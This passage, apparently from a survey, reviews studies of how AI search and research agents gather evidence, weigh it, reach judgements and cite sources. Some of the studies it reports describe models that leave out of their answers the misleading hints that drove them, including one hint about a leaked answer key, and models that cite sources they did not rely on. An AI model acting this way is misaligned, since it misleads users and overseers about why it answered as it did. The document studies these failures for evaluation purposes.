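| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

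Telling Sol to seek contrary evidence undid nearly all the damage from the wrong guess. The instruction to read both sides helped Luna and Sol less, probably because it covers only candidates the agent has already seen. If a search brings up only one name, the agent can follow that instruction perfectly without finding the other candidate.

The results for GLM-5 and MiniMax show why an evaluator shouldn't treat the number of contrary sources opened as a measure of good judgement. GLM-5 was already opening contrary sources, and its accuracy improved by 30 points with almost no change in what it opened, so the instruction seems to have changed how it used what it read. MiniMax opened more contrary documents and became less accurate. Its main problem, which more reading didn't address, was that it often chose the wrong candidate after reading both sides. Xiao and Yu call these tests exploratory,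 and the tests would need repeating before a developer used them to choose an instruction for a particular model.

In another condition, Pagadala and colleagues gave the agent the decisive passage at the start and then let it search freely. This raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, compared with giving an irrelevant passage. In 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron had the passage but kept searching until its budget ran out and never gave an answer. The test used only about 25 questions, all of which the model had previously got wrong.

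More searching can also be wasted effort if the system already has the evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested an automatic fact-checker on 293 claims, using one small model. When they limited it to small collections of relevant passages, a single search found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. More elaborate search procedures used two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain. The fact-checker still wrongly reported that 34 claims had too little evidence, even though it had the complete evidence for 33 of them.

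One of those claims was that Labor Day can't honour what workers have contributed to the country. The fact-checker found a sentence saying that the holiday does honour those contributions, and the model concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false. But it gave "supported" as its verdict. A program that checks verdicts against the evidence detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", so the final answer was wrong even though the search and the reasoning were correct.

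When Pavlíček and colleagues switched to full-sized collections, including about twenty million Wikipedia passages, accuracy with a single search dropped by 17 to 29 points. The elaborate procedures, with their extra searches, didn't recover the loss either. This result is more worrying because evidence was now much harder to find. A stronger model might make better use of the extra searches.

### How a search reinforces its own direction

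An agent's earlier searches can also keep it from finding contrary evidence. Xiao and Yu studied this with questions that take four steps to answer. One question asks which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. The right route goes through the delegation the curator belonged to, while a wrong route, through the organising committee, leads to an unrelated company. Before the agent began, the researchers added a record of ten searches along the wrong route to its history. They counted the agent as having switched to the right route if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from that route.

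A long history might distract a model whatever it contains. For comparison, the researchers therefore used a second history of about the same length, made up of searches for irrelevant documents. The total drop in switching then has two parts:

$$p_0 - p_D = (p_0 - p_N) + (p_N - p_D)$$

Here $p_0$ is the switching rate with no history, $p_N$ the rate with the irrelevant history and $p_D$ the rate with the dead end. For Qwen3-Next these were 100%, 87% and 23.5%. So a long history, even an irrelevant one, lowered the rate by 13 points, and the dead end lowered it by a further 63.5 points. The dead end lowered the rate by between 3.6 and 17.4 points for seven other models and did not lower it for MiniMax.

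Describing the same searches as another assistant's notes made no detectable difference to any model, so this behaviour doesn't seem to come from the reluctance people can have to give up on something they have put work into. Some of the effect may come from following instructions, because the prompt told the agent to continue from where it had left off. After ten searches on one route, that could reasonably mean staying on it.

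The researchers also rigged an agent's first five searches to lead it into the dead end, without giving it a prewritten history. Qwen3-Next's main problem in this version was finishing too early, as only 25 of its 200 runs lasted long enough to include a normal search. In 24 of those 25 runs, it then switched.

Deep research agents show a similar pattern on harder tasks. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined failed runs and found that agents often follow one of several plausible directions before comparing them, then run further searches that reinforce the choice. Their remedy, HypoSearch, explores several hypotheses in separate, limited branches and compares the evidence before committing to one. This raised Qwen3.5-122B's score on one benchmark from 46.7 to 60.0. Branching would help somewhat just by widening the search, but HypoSearch also outperformed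 standard parallel search methods and used fewer tool calls than five independent runs.

Xiao and colleagues, whose *Search Shapes Conclusions* defined the candidate pool, measured how quickly two searches diverge. They ran a public research agent twice on each question, starting with the same query. One run listed supporting documents first, and the other listed opposing documents first. By the fourth search, the agent's queries differed in 63.9% of the pairs. Both runs used the same random draws, so the order of the documents caused the divergence, not chance.

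In *DeepRewind*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (September 2026) ranked five competing beliefs by plausibility and started a GPT-4o agent from either the most or the least plausible one. When the agent started from the most plausible belief, 24.0% of the conclusions it accepted along the way later conflicted with evidence it collected, compared with 46.4% when it started from the least plausible. Before the agent accepts conclusions, their system estimates how hard each would be to undo and blocks the risky ones. This reduced the 46.4% to 20.2%.

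The researchers counted these conflicts afterwards from the full record of each run, using the same rule with and without the system. They also compared the final reports. On one benchmark, with the worst starting belief, the share of expected findings that appeared in the report rose from 12.9% to 17.9%, but the agent still missed more than four-fifths of them.

### How models test their own guesses

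*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how models choose evidence in a simpler experiment, with no documents and nobody else's opinion involved. It adapts a 1960 psychology experiment by Peter Wason, in which participants learned that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and tried to discover the rule by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 gets a yes, even though the guess is wrong. Trying 1, 2, 3 also gets a yes, which refutes the guess because those numbers don't fit it.

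Jhaveri and colleagues gave eleven models games of this kind with various hidden rules and up to 45 turns. They called a test compatible if it fitted the model's current guess and incompatible if it didn't, and added up each kind over all games:

$$\text{I:C} = \frac{\text{number of incompatible tests}}{\text{number of compatible tests}}$$

A low ratio means that a model mostly tries examples it expects to get a yes. With the basic prompt, all the models had ratios below 1, ranging from 0.14 to 0.72. Their success rates at finding the rule ranged from 6% to 73%.

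Two prompts adapted from research on people encouraged models to run more varied tests. One asked the model to reverse some property of its last example. The other asked it to look for two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. Jhaveri and colleagues report that such prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%, but these figures match only the results for the six models that reason before answering. For the other five, the average rose from about 19% to 25% with the first prompt and fell to 13% with the second.

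Across models, higher ratios went with more success, but switching on reasoning in the three Qwen3 models raised their success rates and lowered their ratios. Qwen3-32B went from 33% to 41% success while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. So a model can get better at finding the rule while running fewer tests that contradict its guess.

Looking for confirmation isn't always a mistake. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that testing a case that fits a guess can refute the guess if it is too broad. If the guess is "any increasing numbers" and the real rule is "going up by two", then 1, 5, 9 fits the guess but breaks the rule, which shows that the guess is wrong. Similarly, an agent that searches for successful trials of the falls programme may come across a failed one. An evaluator who looked only at the wording of the agent's queries would miss that it had found contrary evidence.

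Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models on tests produced with the first prompt. The habit carried over to a game about which objects switch on a machine, and it helped a small model correct its mistakes in mathematics. They didn't test whether the habit carries over to searching for documents. Searching is also harder in one respect, because search results may be false, whereas the game's feedback is always true.

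*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) found similar habits in agents that carry out research tasks. In 53% of the records, an agent stated a hypothesis without designing an experiment to test it. In only 26% of the records, an agent revised a belief because the evidence refuted it.

### Estimating what the whole pool supports

Xiao and Yu could see what an agent had missed, but not how far its evidence as a whole had drifted from the evidence available. Xiao and colleagues put a number on this. They give each document $i$ a score $Y_i$ between −1 and 1, depending on which side it supports and how strongly. For a pool of $N$ documents, the average score is

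$$\theta^* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i$$

They compare the pool's average score with the average for the documents that the agent opened. In the falls example, favourable trials score +1 and contrary ones score −1. The pool has twelve favourable trials and eight contrary ones, so its average is +0.2. The agent opened four favourable trials and one contrary trial, which average +0.6. An evaluator who knows every score can compare the two averages directly.

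Often the evaluator knows which documents are in the pool but hasn't scored them all. Xiao and colleagues then estimate the pool average from the ones the agent opened, in much the same way as a pollster corrects for groups who seldom answer the phone. If the agent was unlikely to open a document but did so anyway, that document has to stand in for others like it and counts for more. Their formula is

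$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{m} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Y_{J_t} - m_{J_t}}{N\,p_t\,s_t}$$

Here $m_i$ is a prediction of document $i$'s score, made before the search, and $\bar{m}$ is the average prediction for the whole pool. The agent may search for up to $K$ rounds and stops after $T$. In round $t$ it opens document $J_t$, chosen with probability $p_t$, and $s_t$ is the probability that the search reaches round $t$. The formula starts from the predictions and adjusts them by how wrong they were for the documents the agent opened.

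Suppose a pool has just two documents, with scores of +1 and −1, so its true average is 0. Both predictions are 0. The agent opens one document, choosing the favourable one with probability 0.8 and the contrary one with probability 0.2. Over many runs, the average score of what it opens is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The corrected estimate is

$$\frac{1}{2 \times 0.8} = 0.625 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{-1}{2 \times 0.2} = -2.5$$

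The first comes up 80% of the time and the second 20%, so they average 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the correct value. But no single run gives an estimate near 0, and −2.5 isn't a possible average.

To reduce such swings, Xiao and colleagues move the estimate part of the way back towards the average prediction, which they call shrinkage, and cut off anything outside the range from −1 to 1:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{shrunk}} = \bar{m} + \lambda\,(\hat{\theta} - \bar{m})$$

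If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the two estimates become 0.3125 and −1.25, and the cut-off raises the second to −1. The average over many runs is now 0.05, which is slightly wrong, but the typical error in a single run drops from 1.0 to 0.45. Shrinkage works especially well here because the prediction is exactly right. With a poor prediction, it would pull the estimate towards the wrong number.

The correction also fails if the agent had no chance of opening some documents, because nothing it read can represent them. In that case, Xiao and colleagues give a range of possible averages. Suppose the falls agent could only have reached the ten trials that surfaced, seven favourable and three contrary, with an average of +0.4. The other ten could all have been contrary or all favourable, so the pool average could be anywhere from −0.3 to +0.7, and the evaluator couldn't say which side the evidence favoured.

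The main test used 200 questions from medical reviews, with 3,169 studies in total. Using the average of the opened studies to estimate the average of the whole pool gave a typical error of 0.174. The corrected estimate lowered the error by 9.2%, to 0.158. It also depended less on document order, and the gap between estimates made with supporting studies listed first and those made with opposing studies listed first shrank by 39.4%. The scores record only whether a study found that an outcome rose or fell, so a weak study can count as much as a strong one.

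With Open Deep Research, a public agent, on 36 debatable claims, the correction reduced the error after two searches by 60.1%, from 0.573 to 0.229, and the effect of document order by 87.2%. Nearly all the improvement in accuracy came from predicting the scores in advance, since the predictions alone, without anything the agent had read, gave an error of 0.240. The medical questions are better evidence for the correction itself, because the predictions alone did worse there than the average of the opened studies.

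Xiao and colleagues also compared their method with simple shrinkage at equal accuracy. Their method depended less on document order in 10 of 28 cases, with no detectable difference in the other 18. In longer searches on the debatable claims, they were outperformed on error by a simpler method, which moved the average from the opened documents most of the way towards a typical value from other questions. Its error was 0.243, compared with 0.310 for theirs, but document order affected it more.

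The correction would be difficult to use on a commercial product because the evaluator needs a fixed pool and the probability of each choice the agent made, and products don't usually provide either. Even for the public agent, the researchers had to replace the web search tool with their own.

### Why a corrected estimate can't measure the effect of a search

A hospital choosing between two search agents couldn't tell which one searches in a more one-sided way by comparing their corrected estimates. Suppose one agent opens four favourable falls trials and one contrary trial, for an average of +0.6, and the other opens one favourable trial and four contrary ones, for an average of −0.6. These averages differ by 1.2 on a scale from −1 to +1. But if the correction works, both corrected estimates should be about +0.2, the average of the pool, so the difference between them should be about zero.

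Xiao and colleagues prove that this is true of any method that gives the right pool average, on average, however the agent searches. If $g$ and $g'$ are two ways of searching, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{\theta}(g) - \hat{\theta}(g')] = \theta^* - \theta^* = 0$$

A better correction removes more of the difference that the hospital wants to measure. To measure the effect of a search method, an evaluator has to change the method and run the agent again.

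One experiment used 4,800 runs on medical questions. In some runs the agent chose which studies to open, and in others a program chose them at random. Separately, either the agent decided when to stop or the search always lasted ten rounds. Comparing corrected estimates did not reliably show how much the agent's choice of studies had changed the evidence it read, with correlations of only 0.27 and 0.24 for the two models tested.

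Each combination ran three times per question. The effect of letting the agent choose its studies was fairly consistent across runs, with a repeatability of about 0.68, where 1 is perfect. The effect of letting it decide when to stop had a repeatability of only about 0.10. An evaluator might therefore need only a few runs to see that an agent tends to open one-sided studies on a particular question, but many more to tell whether it tends to stop too soon.

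## Tests of whether evidence that was read changes the judgement

Some agents in the search experiments opened a document containing the right answer and still gave the wrong one. Evaluators can't tell from logs whether such a document affected the agent's judgement. Asking the model about the document isn't enough either, because a model can repeat a fact that played no part in its judgement. A better test is to remove the evidence, ask for the judgement again and see whether it changes.

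### Marginal influence

The marginal influence of a piece of evidence is the model's judgement with the evidence present, minus its average judgement when neutral text takes the evidence's place and all else stays fixed. With five neutral replacements, this is

$$U = J(E) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5} J(N_m)$$

where $J$ is the judgement as a number, $E$ is the input with the evidence and $N_m$ is the same input with the $m$th neutral replacement.

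Suppose an evaluator gives a model the five falls trials that the agent opened, including the contrary one, and asks how likely it is that the programme works. The model answers 83%. The evaluator then replaces the contrary trial with each of five irrelevant passages of the same length in turn, and the model answers 82%, 83%, 84%, 85% and 86%, an average of 84%. The trial's marginal influence is therefore −1 percentage point. In the earlier calculation, a contrary trial divided the odds by 1.5 and lowered the probability from 83.5% to 77.1%, so the influence should have been about −6 points.

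The example also shows why one replacement passage isn't enough. If the evaluator had used only the first, the contrary trial would have seemed to make the model more confident. Irrelevant passages alone can move the answer by a few points, so a one-point change may be noise.

The measure can miss evidence that appears twice. If the input contains two reports of the same trial, removing either one leaves the other, so each may have no measured influence even though the pair has a lot. The evaluator has to remove both together. Percentage points can also mislead, because the contrary trial that takes 6 points off 83.5% would take only half a point off 99%.

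### A risk that the model could report but didn't use

In *Reading Is Not Using*, a preliminary draft from August 2026, Liu and Liu measured marginal influence in AI systems acting as investment analysts. They took the annual reports of twelve US companies and wrote one paragraph for each that disclosed a specific risk, such as a legal settlement or a loan condition the company was close to breaching. They discarded any risk that would have required changes elsewhere in the report.

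The researchers condensed each report into a short file that included the risk, then added accounting and legal text unrelated to the company until the file reached 2,000, 8,000, 32,000 or 128,000 tokens. The model then had to choose between buying, holding and selling. The added text gave it no reason to take the risk less seriously. In separate runs, the researchers asked the model directly what information the file contained about the risk.

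In the 2,000-token file, the paragraph raised the main model's probability of selling by 3.2 percentage points. At 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, it had no more effect than irrelevant paragraphs inserted for comparison. The model still answered the direct questions correctly for all twelve companies at every length. The table shows the paragraph's influence in percentage points when the unrelated text came first.

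| Model | Judgement | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base (main model) | Sell | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sell | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Sell | 4.7 | 1.8 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Sell | 10.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| qwen3.8-max | Default within a year | 6.1 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.1 |

The paragraph's influence also faded when the researchers asked the main model whether a credit downgrade was likely, so the result didn't depend on the wording of the investment question. The file's length seemed to matter more than the distance between the risk and the question. In an 8,000-token file, moving the risk from 1,000 to 5,500 tokens before the question made almost no difference. Lengthening the file to 32,000 tokens while keeping the risk 1,000 tokens from the question lowered its influence by 0.8 points.

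The risk kept influencing the stronger models' judgements at longer file lengths. Qwen3.5-27B still responded to it at 128,000 tokens, though only about a third as strongly as in the short file. For qwen3.8-max, a commercial model, the influence fell by about half, but with only twelve companies the drop could easily be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at the bottom of the commercial range, also got worse at finding the risk. In the longer files it answered the direct questions correctly for seven companies, down from twelve.

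The main model is also a base model, which an investor would not use because it lacks the further training that turns a model into an assistant. Liu and Liu chose it because the tools they needed to look inside a model existed only for base models. When the unrelated text came first, the risk made the version with that further training less inclined to sell in files of 8,000 tokens or more. When the unrelated text came last, the risk made that version more inclined to sell in files of 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. Liu and Liu have no explanation for this odd behaviour.

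*General Decision Models* (2026) reports that two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, also made less accurate decisions as inputs grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and that they used evidence from the middle of the input least. But accuracy is a cruder measure than marginal influence, because it doesn't distinguish a model that can't find a fact from one that finds it and doesn't use it.

### Twenty real filings

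To check that the effect didn't come from paragraphs they had written themselves, Liu and Liu took twenty real annual reports and removed from each a disclosure that the company had written. They also deleted every other passage that repeated the same amounts, both from the version with the disclosure and from the version without it, which deals with the problem of duplicates.

In excerpts of about 2,000 tokens, the real disclosures raised Qwen3.5-27B's probability of selling by an average of 3.7 points, with a margin of error that just included zero. For the sixteen disclosures that were clearly bad news, the effect was 4.2 points and the margin of error excluded zero. In the complete reports the effect was 0.0 points, although the model correctly answered direct questions about all twenty disclosures.

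This is weaker evidence than the main experiment, even though the documents are real. A complete report contains much more information about the same company, some of which may justify giving one disclosure less weight. The main model didn't respond to the real disclosures even in the excerpts, so the finding comes from a single model.

### How the risk reaches the judgement

Liu and Liu also looked inside the main model. The risk left the same traces at its position in the file, however long the file was, so the model had read the paragraph. That information could then reach the judgement through the attention mechanism, which lets the model look back at earlier text, or through a fixed-size running summary, which the model updates as it reads.

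The researchers separated the effects of the model's running summary and its stored text by processing two files, one with the risk and one with a neutral paragraph instead, and combining the summary from one with the stored text from the other. When only the summary lacked the risk, about 65% of the risk's influence disappeared. When only the summary contained it, about 44% of the influence appeared, although the text being processed didn't mention the risk. Blocking the model from looking back at the risk paragraph removed 44% to 48% of the influence. These shares don't add up to 100% because the summary and the stored text affect each other.

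All of these interventions used 2,000-token files, in which the risk still had its full influence. They give good evidence of how the risk reaches the judgement, but not of why it loses influence in long files. Liu and Liu suspect that unrelated text crowds the risk out of the summary. That fits the finding that total length matters more than distance, but they haven't tested it directly.

### Remedies

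Liu and Liu compared several ways of organising the task for the main model. The table gives the influence of the risk in percentage points.

| Procedure | 2,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Read the file and decide | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Take notes on each part, then decide from the notes alone | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Repeat the risk paragraph word for word just before the question | 0.2 | 1.3 |
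| First answer a question about the risk, then decide with that answer and the file in view | 12.6 | 8.5 |

Even when the whole file fitted into one part, the model left the risk out of its notes in all 24 cases. The notes had a length limit, and the model filled them with revenue, expenses and cash from the start of each part. Research systems in which one model summarises documents for another, such as Anthropic's, could lose a single contrary trial in the same way.

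More reasoning didn't help either. It reduced the risk's influence on the judgement, though Liu and Liu tested this only on qwen3.8-max. In the short file, the influence fell from 6.1 points without reasoning to about 2 with it. In the longest file, it fell from 3.1 points without reasoning to 2.2 with low reasoning effort and 0.2 with the highest.

The successful procedure put a short, structured statement of the risk and its amounts next to the decision. Statements written by the researchers worked about as well as the model's own, so software or a person could supply them. The procedure also worked on twelve complete annual reports with an inserted risk, raising the risk's influence from −0.4 to 4.3 points.

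But Liu and Liu knew which fact mattered and asked about it by name. A user who doesn't know that a contrary trial exists can't do that. A developer could instead have the system list any evidence in its sources against the leading answer, and how strongly it counts, before the system decides. That seems worth trying, but Liu and Liu didn't test it. Their procedure may also make a model overreact, since even in the short file it gave the risk four times its usual influence.

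*What Counts as Evidence?* found a similar gap between identifying the source with the better record and choosing it when two sources disagree. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The sources differed in no other way, so the better record seems a good reason to choose one. The researchers swapped the records to see whether the model's choice changed. GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B both identified the source with the better record almost every time, but the swap completely reversed GPT-6 Sol's choices and had no overall effect on Qwen3.8-27B's. The effect was 33 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.4.

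For the older Qwen3.5-27B, restating the facts in ordinary prose raised the effect of a swap from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Putting them in a structured record didn't raise it further, but adding a rule for weighing them raised it to 64.4. Structure may therefore matter less than Liu and Liu's results suggest, and instructions on how to use the evidence may be more important. A smaller Qwen model hardly responded to the records under any of these conditions.

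### When no influence is the right amount

Evidence may leave a model's judgement unchanged because it should. A settlement that a company can easily afford isn't a reason to sell its shares, and a second copy of a trial report isn't a reason to think differently about the programme. An evaluator who counted every unchanged judgement as a failure would reward models for overreacting to unimportant evidence.

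A risk may have no effect on a model's judgement because it is immaterial, so a single finding of no effect doesn't show that the model was wrong to ignore it. Liu and Liu, however, compared the same fact in files of different lengths, and unrelated text shouldn't change how much influence a risk has. The model was therefore wrong either to react to the risk in the short file or to ignore it in the long one, though the comparison alone doesn't show which.

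Liu and Liu built a severity ladder by writing seven versions of each risk, from nearly harmless to close to default. In the short file, the main model's probability of selling was 23 points higher for the worst version than for the mildest. In the longest file, the difference was only 4 points. News that a company is close to default matters to an investor, so a response this small is hard to defend. The model could still partly rank the risks in the longest file, where it put 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with 93% in the short file.

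On the ladder, qwen3.8-max's range shrank only from 35.8 to 31.5 points. Even in a very long file, the model still responded strongly to differences in severity, so its weaker response to an ordinary disclosure is less worrying.

A model can pass this kind of test and still make poor judgements. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) had Qwen3-8B estimate the risk that an intensive care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They varied the patient's breathing measurements in three steps. Worsening measurements raised the estimate by an average of 16, 31 and 45 percentage points, improving ones lowered it by 12, 19 and 26, and neutral information left it unchanged. But on real records, the model barely distinguished patients who would need a ventilator from those who wouldn't, scoring 0.545 on a scale where 0.5 is chance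 and 1 is perfect.

The model's own earlier estimate also strongly influenced its new one. With the measurements fixed, changing the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by 26 points. Some influence is reasonable, because an earlier estimate may contain useful information, but in the real records, seeing it made the model's error larger in 46% of cases and smaller in only 30%. Telling the model to consider the current evidence first, or warning it that the earlier estimate might be wrong, didn't solve the problem.

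Zeng and Zhang had more success with a filter that used the earlier estimate only if it moved the prediction in the same direction as the patient's measurements. The share of changed predictions that became worse fell from 60% to 47%. But the filter used the earlier estimate in only 6% of cases, and the predictions it kept were still no more accurate on average than those made without the estimate.

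An evaluator needs an outside standard to judge whether new evidence changes a system's judgement by the right amount. In medicine, script concordance tests provide one. The test-taker reads a case, then a new finding, and rates how much the finding changes the likelihood of a diagnosis. In *ER-Reason* (2025), a benchmark built from emergency room notes, two physicians independently rated each new finding from −2 to +2, and a third settled disagreements. McCoy and colleagues collected 750 such questions in *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (2025). According to AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test*, the models often did worse than senior residents because they were overconfident.

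An expert standard can show when a model dismisses an important finding or overreacts to a trivial one. But a rating of +1 doesn't correspond to a fixed number of percentage points, and experts disagree. The falls example has an exact answer only because it assumes how informative each trial is.

### Noticing a conflict and acting on it

Several of the tests with fixed documents give a model credit for acknowledging a disagreement. A model could get that credit by mentioning the contrary falls trial, and then recommend the programme as confidently as if the trial didn't exist.

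In *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (May 2026), Yu, Xing and colleagues tested whether models give safer advice when they acknowledge contradictory evidence. They used six invented conversations about health, technical safety, finance and the environment. At each of four turns, the model receives more documents and keeps the earlier ones, and some of the documents are misleading. The user asks the model to reconcile the conflict in the third turn and asks what to do in the fourth.

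Models that acknowledged the contradiction more often did not give safer recommendations. Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged it most often, in 51% of conversations, and an automated judge rated 67% of its final recommendations dangerous. Mistral-7B acknowledged it in 12%, and the judge rated 18% of its final recommendations dangerous. Comparisons within each model are better evidence, because models differ in many other ways. In a sample rated by people, the four main models gave dangerous advice about as often after acknowledging the contradiction as they did without acknowledging it, with differences of at most 2.2 percentage points.

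The models were small and old, and the automated grading was weak. The four main models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest in the follow-up tests had 32 billion. A keyword search was used to detect whether a model had acknowledged a contradiction, and "however" alone accounted for 41% to 68% of the matches. The language model used to judge danger agreed with people only slightly more than expected by chance, and rated 41% of one sample dangerous, compared with 15% for people.

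This makes the exact rates and some of the comparisons unreliable. Telling Mistral-7B to reconcile the documents first seemed to triple its rate of dangerous advice, but the human ratings showed no increase. Telling Qwen2.5-7B that it could express uncertainty roughly halved its dangerous advice in both the judge's and the human ratings, but the same prompt made Llama-3-8B worse in the judge's ratings.

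Yu and colleagues also conclude that the gap between acknowledging a conflict and acting on it grows with model size, but this conclusion rests on one family of models and few human-rated cases. The study gives evaluators a good reason to score a system's recommendation separately from whether it acknowledges the conflict. It doesn't show that today's best systems give dangerous advice, and GPT-4o gave almost none with a plain prompt.

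A model can also rely on evidence more than its own written reasoning justifies. *Reading Too Much into Context* (September 2026) includes a manual check of the written reasoning from 48 runs in which the model had seen a passage before making a decision. The model used the passage to support its recommendation in all 48 runs, including 25 in which it had first noted a limitation. For example, one model noted that a passage showed only a correlation, then relied on it to recommend publishing after a single proofread. The runs were not a random sample, so they don't show how common this is.

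### Influences that the answer leaves out

Reasoning models write out a long working text before they answer, and users may see only the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (March 2026), Young gave twelve open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, to look for influences that appear in the working text but not in the answer. One hint said that a professor favoured the wrong option, and another said that someone had got it from the answer key without permission. Young searched both texts for words related to the hint in the 10,506 cases where a model chose the wrong option that the hint suggested.

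| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning doesn't mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In more than half of the cases, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. The share ranged from 20% for Qwen3.5-27B to 95% for Step-3.5-Flash, and it also depended on the hint. When models followed the professor, this was acknowledged in both the reasoning and the answer 59% of the time. When the hint was about staying consistent with earlier answers, it appeared only in the reasoning in 72% of cases.

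The keyword search probably exaggerates the difference. For some hints it looked for ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which are more likely to appear by chance in thousands of tokens of reasoning than in a short answer. In the models with the highest rates, the answer was often just a letter, which hides the hint's influence but doesn't give a false reason.

Some answers did give an explanation. In a question about diabetes and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning supported one option, but its answer chose the option in the hint and gave a medical explanation that appeared nowhere in the reasoning. A user who read only the answer would think the model had chosen on medical grounds.

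Young used hints rather than contrary evidence, but search agents could leave their reasons out of their answers in the same way. An agent might note in its reasoning that it set aside a contrary falls trial because most participants dropped out, but never mention the trial in its answer.

Access to the reasoning would help, but not in the 11.8% of cases where neither text mentioned the hint. Young counted every answer that matched the hint, so some of those cases may be ones where the model would have picked the same wrong option without it. To check, an evaluator would have to replace the hint with neutral text and ask the question again.

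## Tests of whether citations show the sources that were used

People use a citation to check a sentence, but they also tend to read it as a record of where the system got the sentence. A cited source can support a sentence that the system got from somewhere else. Most tests check only whether the source supports the sentence, because an evaluator can judge that by comparing the two. To find out where the sentence came from, an evaluator has to change the sources and ask the system again.

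### Citation precision and recall

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two scores that evaluators still use. Citation recall is the share of an answer's factual statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement next to them. A test needs both, because a system that cited many irrelevant pages alongside the relevant ones could have high recall but low precision.

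Suppose an agent writes three sentences about the falls programme:

| Sentence | Sources cited | What the sources support |
|---|---|---|
| The programme reduced falls in people over 70. | A, B | A supports all of it, and B is about a different programme |
| It also improved balance and confidence. | C, D | C covers balance, and D covers confidence |
| Most participants were still exercising a year later. | None | Nothing |

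The citations fully support two of the three sentences, so recall is 67%. Three of the four sources, A, C and D, count towards precision, so precision is 75%. C and D each support only half of their sentence, but both count because together they support all of it.

How partial support is counted can change precision a lot. If the agent also cites a source E that covers both balance and confidence, C and D no longer count, and precision falls to two out of five, or 40%. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) has human graders count a partly supporting citation whenever the citations together support the sentence. Under that rule, adding E raises precision to 80%. Anyone comparing scores from different papers has to check which rule each paper used.

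### Support and faithfulness

A citation is faithful if the model relied on the cited source for the claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, illustrate how this differs from support with a model that is asked for the capital of Germany and given some documents. The model can already answer from its training, so it could cite a document that supports the answer without having relied on it.

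| What the model does | Does the document support the answer? | Did the model rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the answer from a document that names Berlin, and cites it | Yes | Yes |
| Uses a document stating that Bonn is no longer the capital, and cites it | No | Yes |
| Answers "Berlin" from memory, then cites a document that agrees | Yes | No |
| Answers "Berlin" from memory, then cites a document that doesn't support it | No | No |

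Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited document supports the statement and the model relied on that document. Only the citation in the top row meets both conditions. They use the term post-rationalization for when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document to cite. The model that does this produces the same text, so nobody can tell the two cases apart by reading it.

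A citation can mislead readers about how a model reached its answer, even when the document supports that answer. This hardly matters for simple facts such as capital cities. Researchers also often write down something they already know and then look for a paper to cite, and their readers can still check it. But suppose a model learned in training that exercise prevents falls, wrote that, and attached three trials that agree. A reader would assume that the trials had led to the conclusion, when the model would have written the same sentence whatever they had found.

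The two standards can also conflict. Liu, Zhang and Liang want a citation for every factual statement, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. Wallat and colleagues think a model that answers from memory should leave out the citation or name its own memory as the source. A system could satisfy both by marking separately where a claim came from and where a reader can check it, but an ordinary link doesn't distinguish the two.

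### The planting probe

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization by trying to lure citations to the wrong place. The test has three steps:

1. A model answers a question from several passages and cites them.
2. The evaluator copies a few words of the answer into a passage that the model didn't cite for that claim.
3. The model answers again, and the evaluator checks whether it now cites the altered passage.

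The researchers used Command R+, a model that Cohere trained for RAG. Asked who played Apollo Creed in the film *Rocky*, it correctly named Carl Weathers. The researchers then added the words "Carl Weathers" to a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model also cited that text. The model cited the altered text for 12% of claims when the text came from an unrelated question, and for 57% when it was a relevant passage that the model had originally left uncited. These figures cover only the cases where the new answer repeated the original words, about two-thirds of the total.

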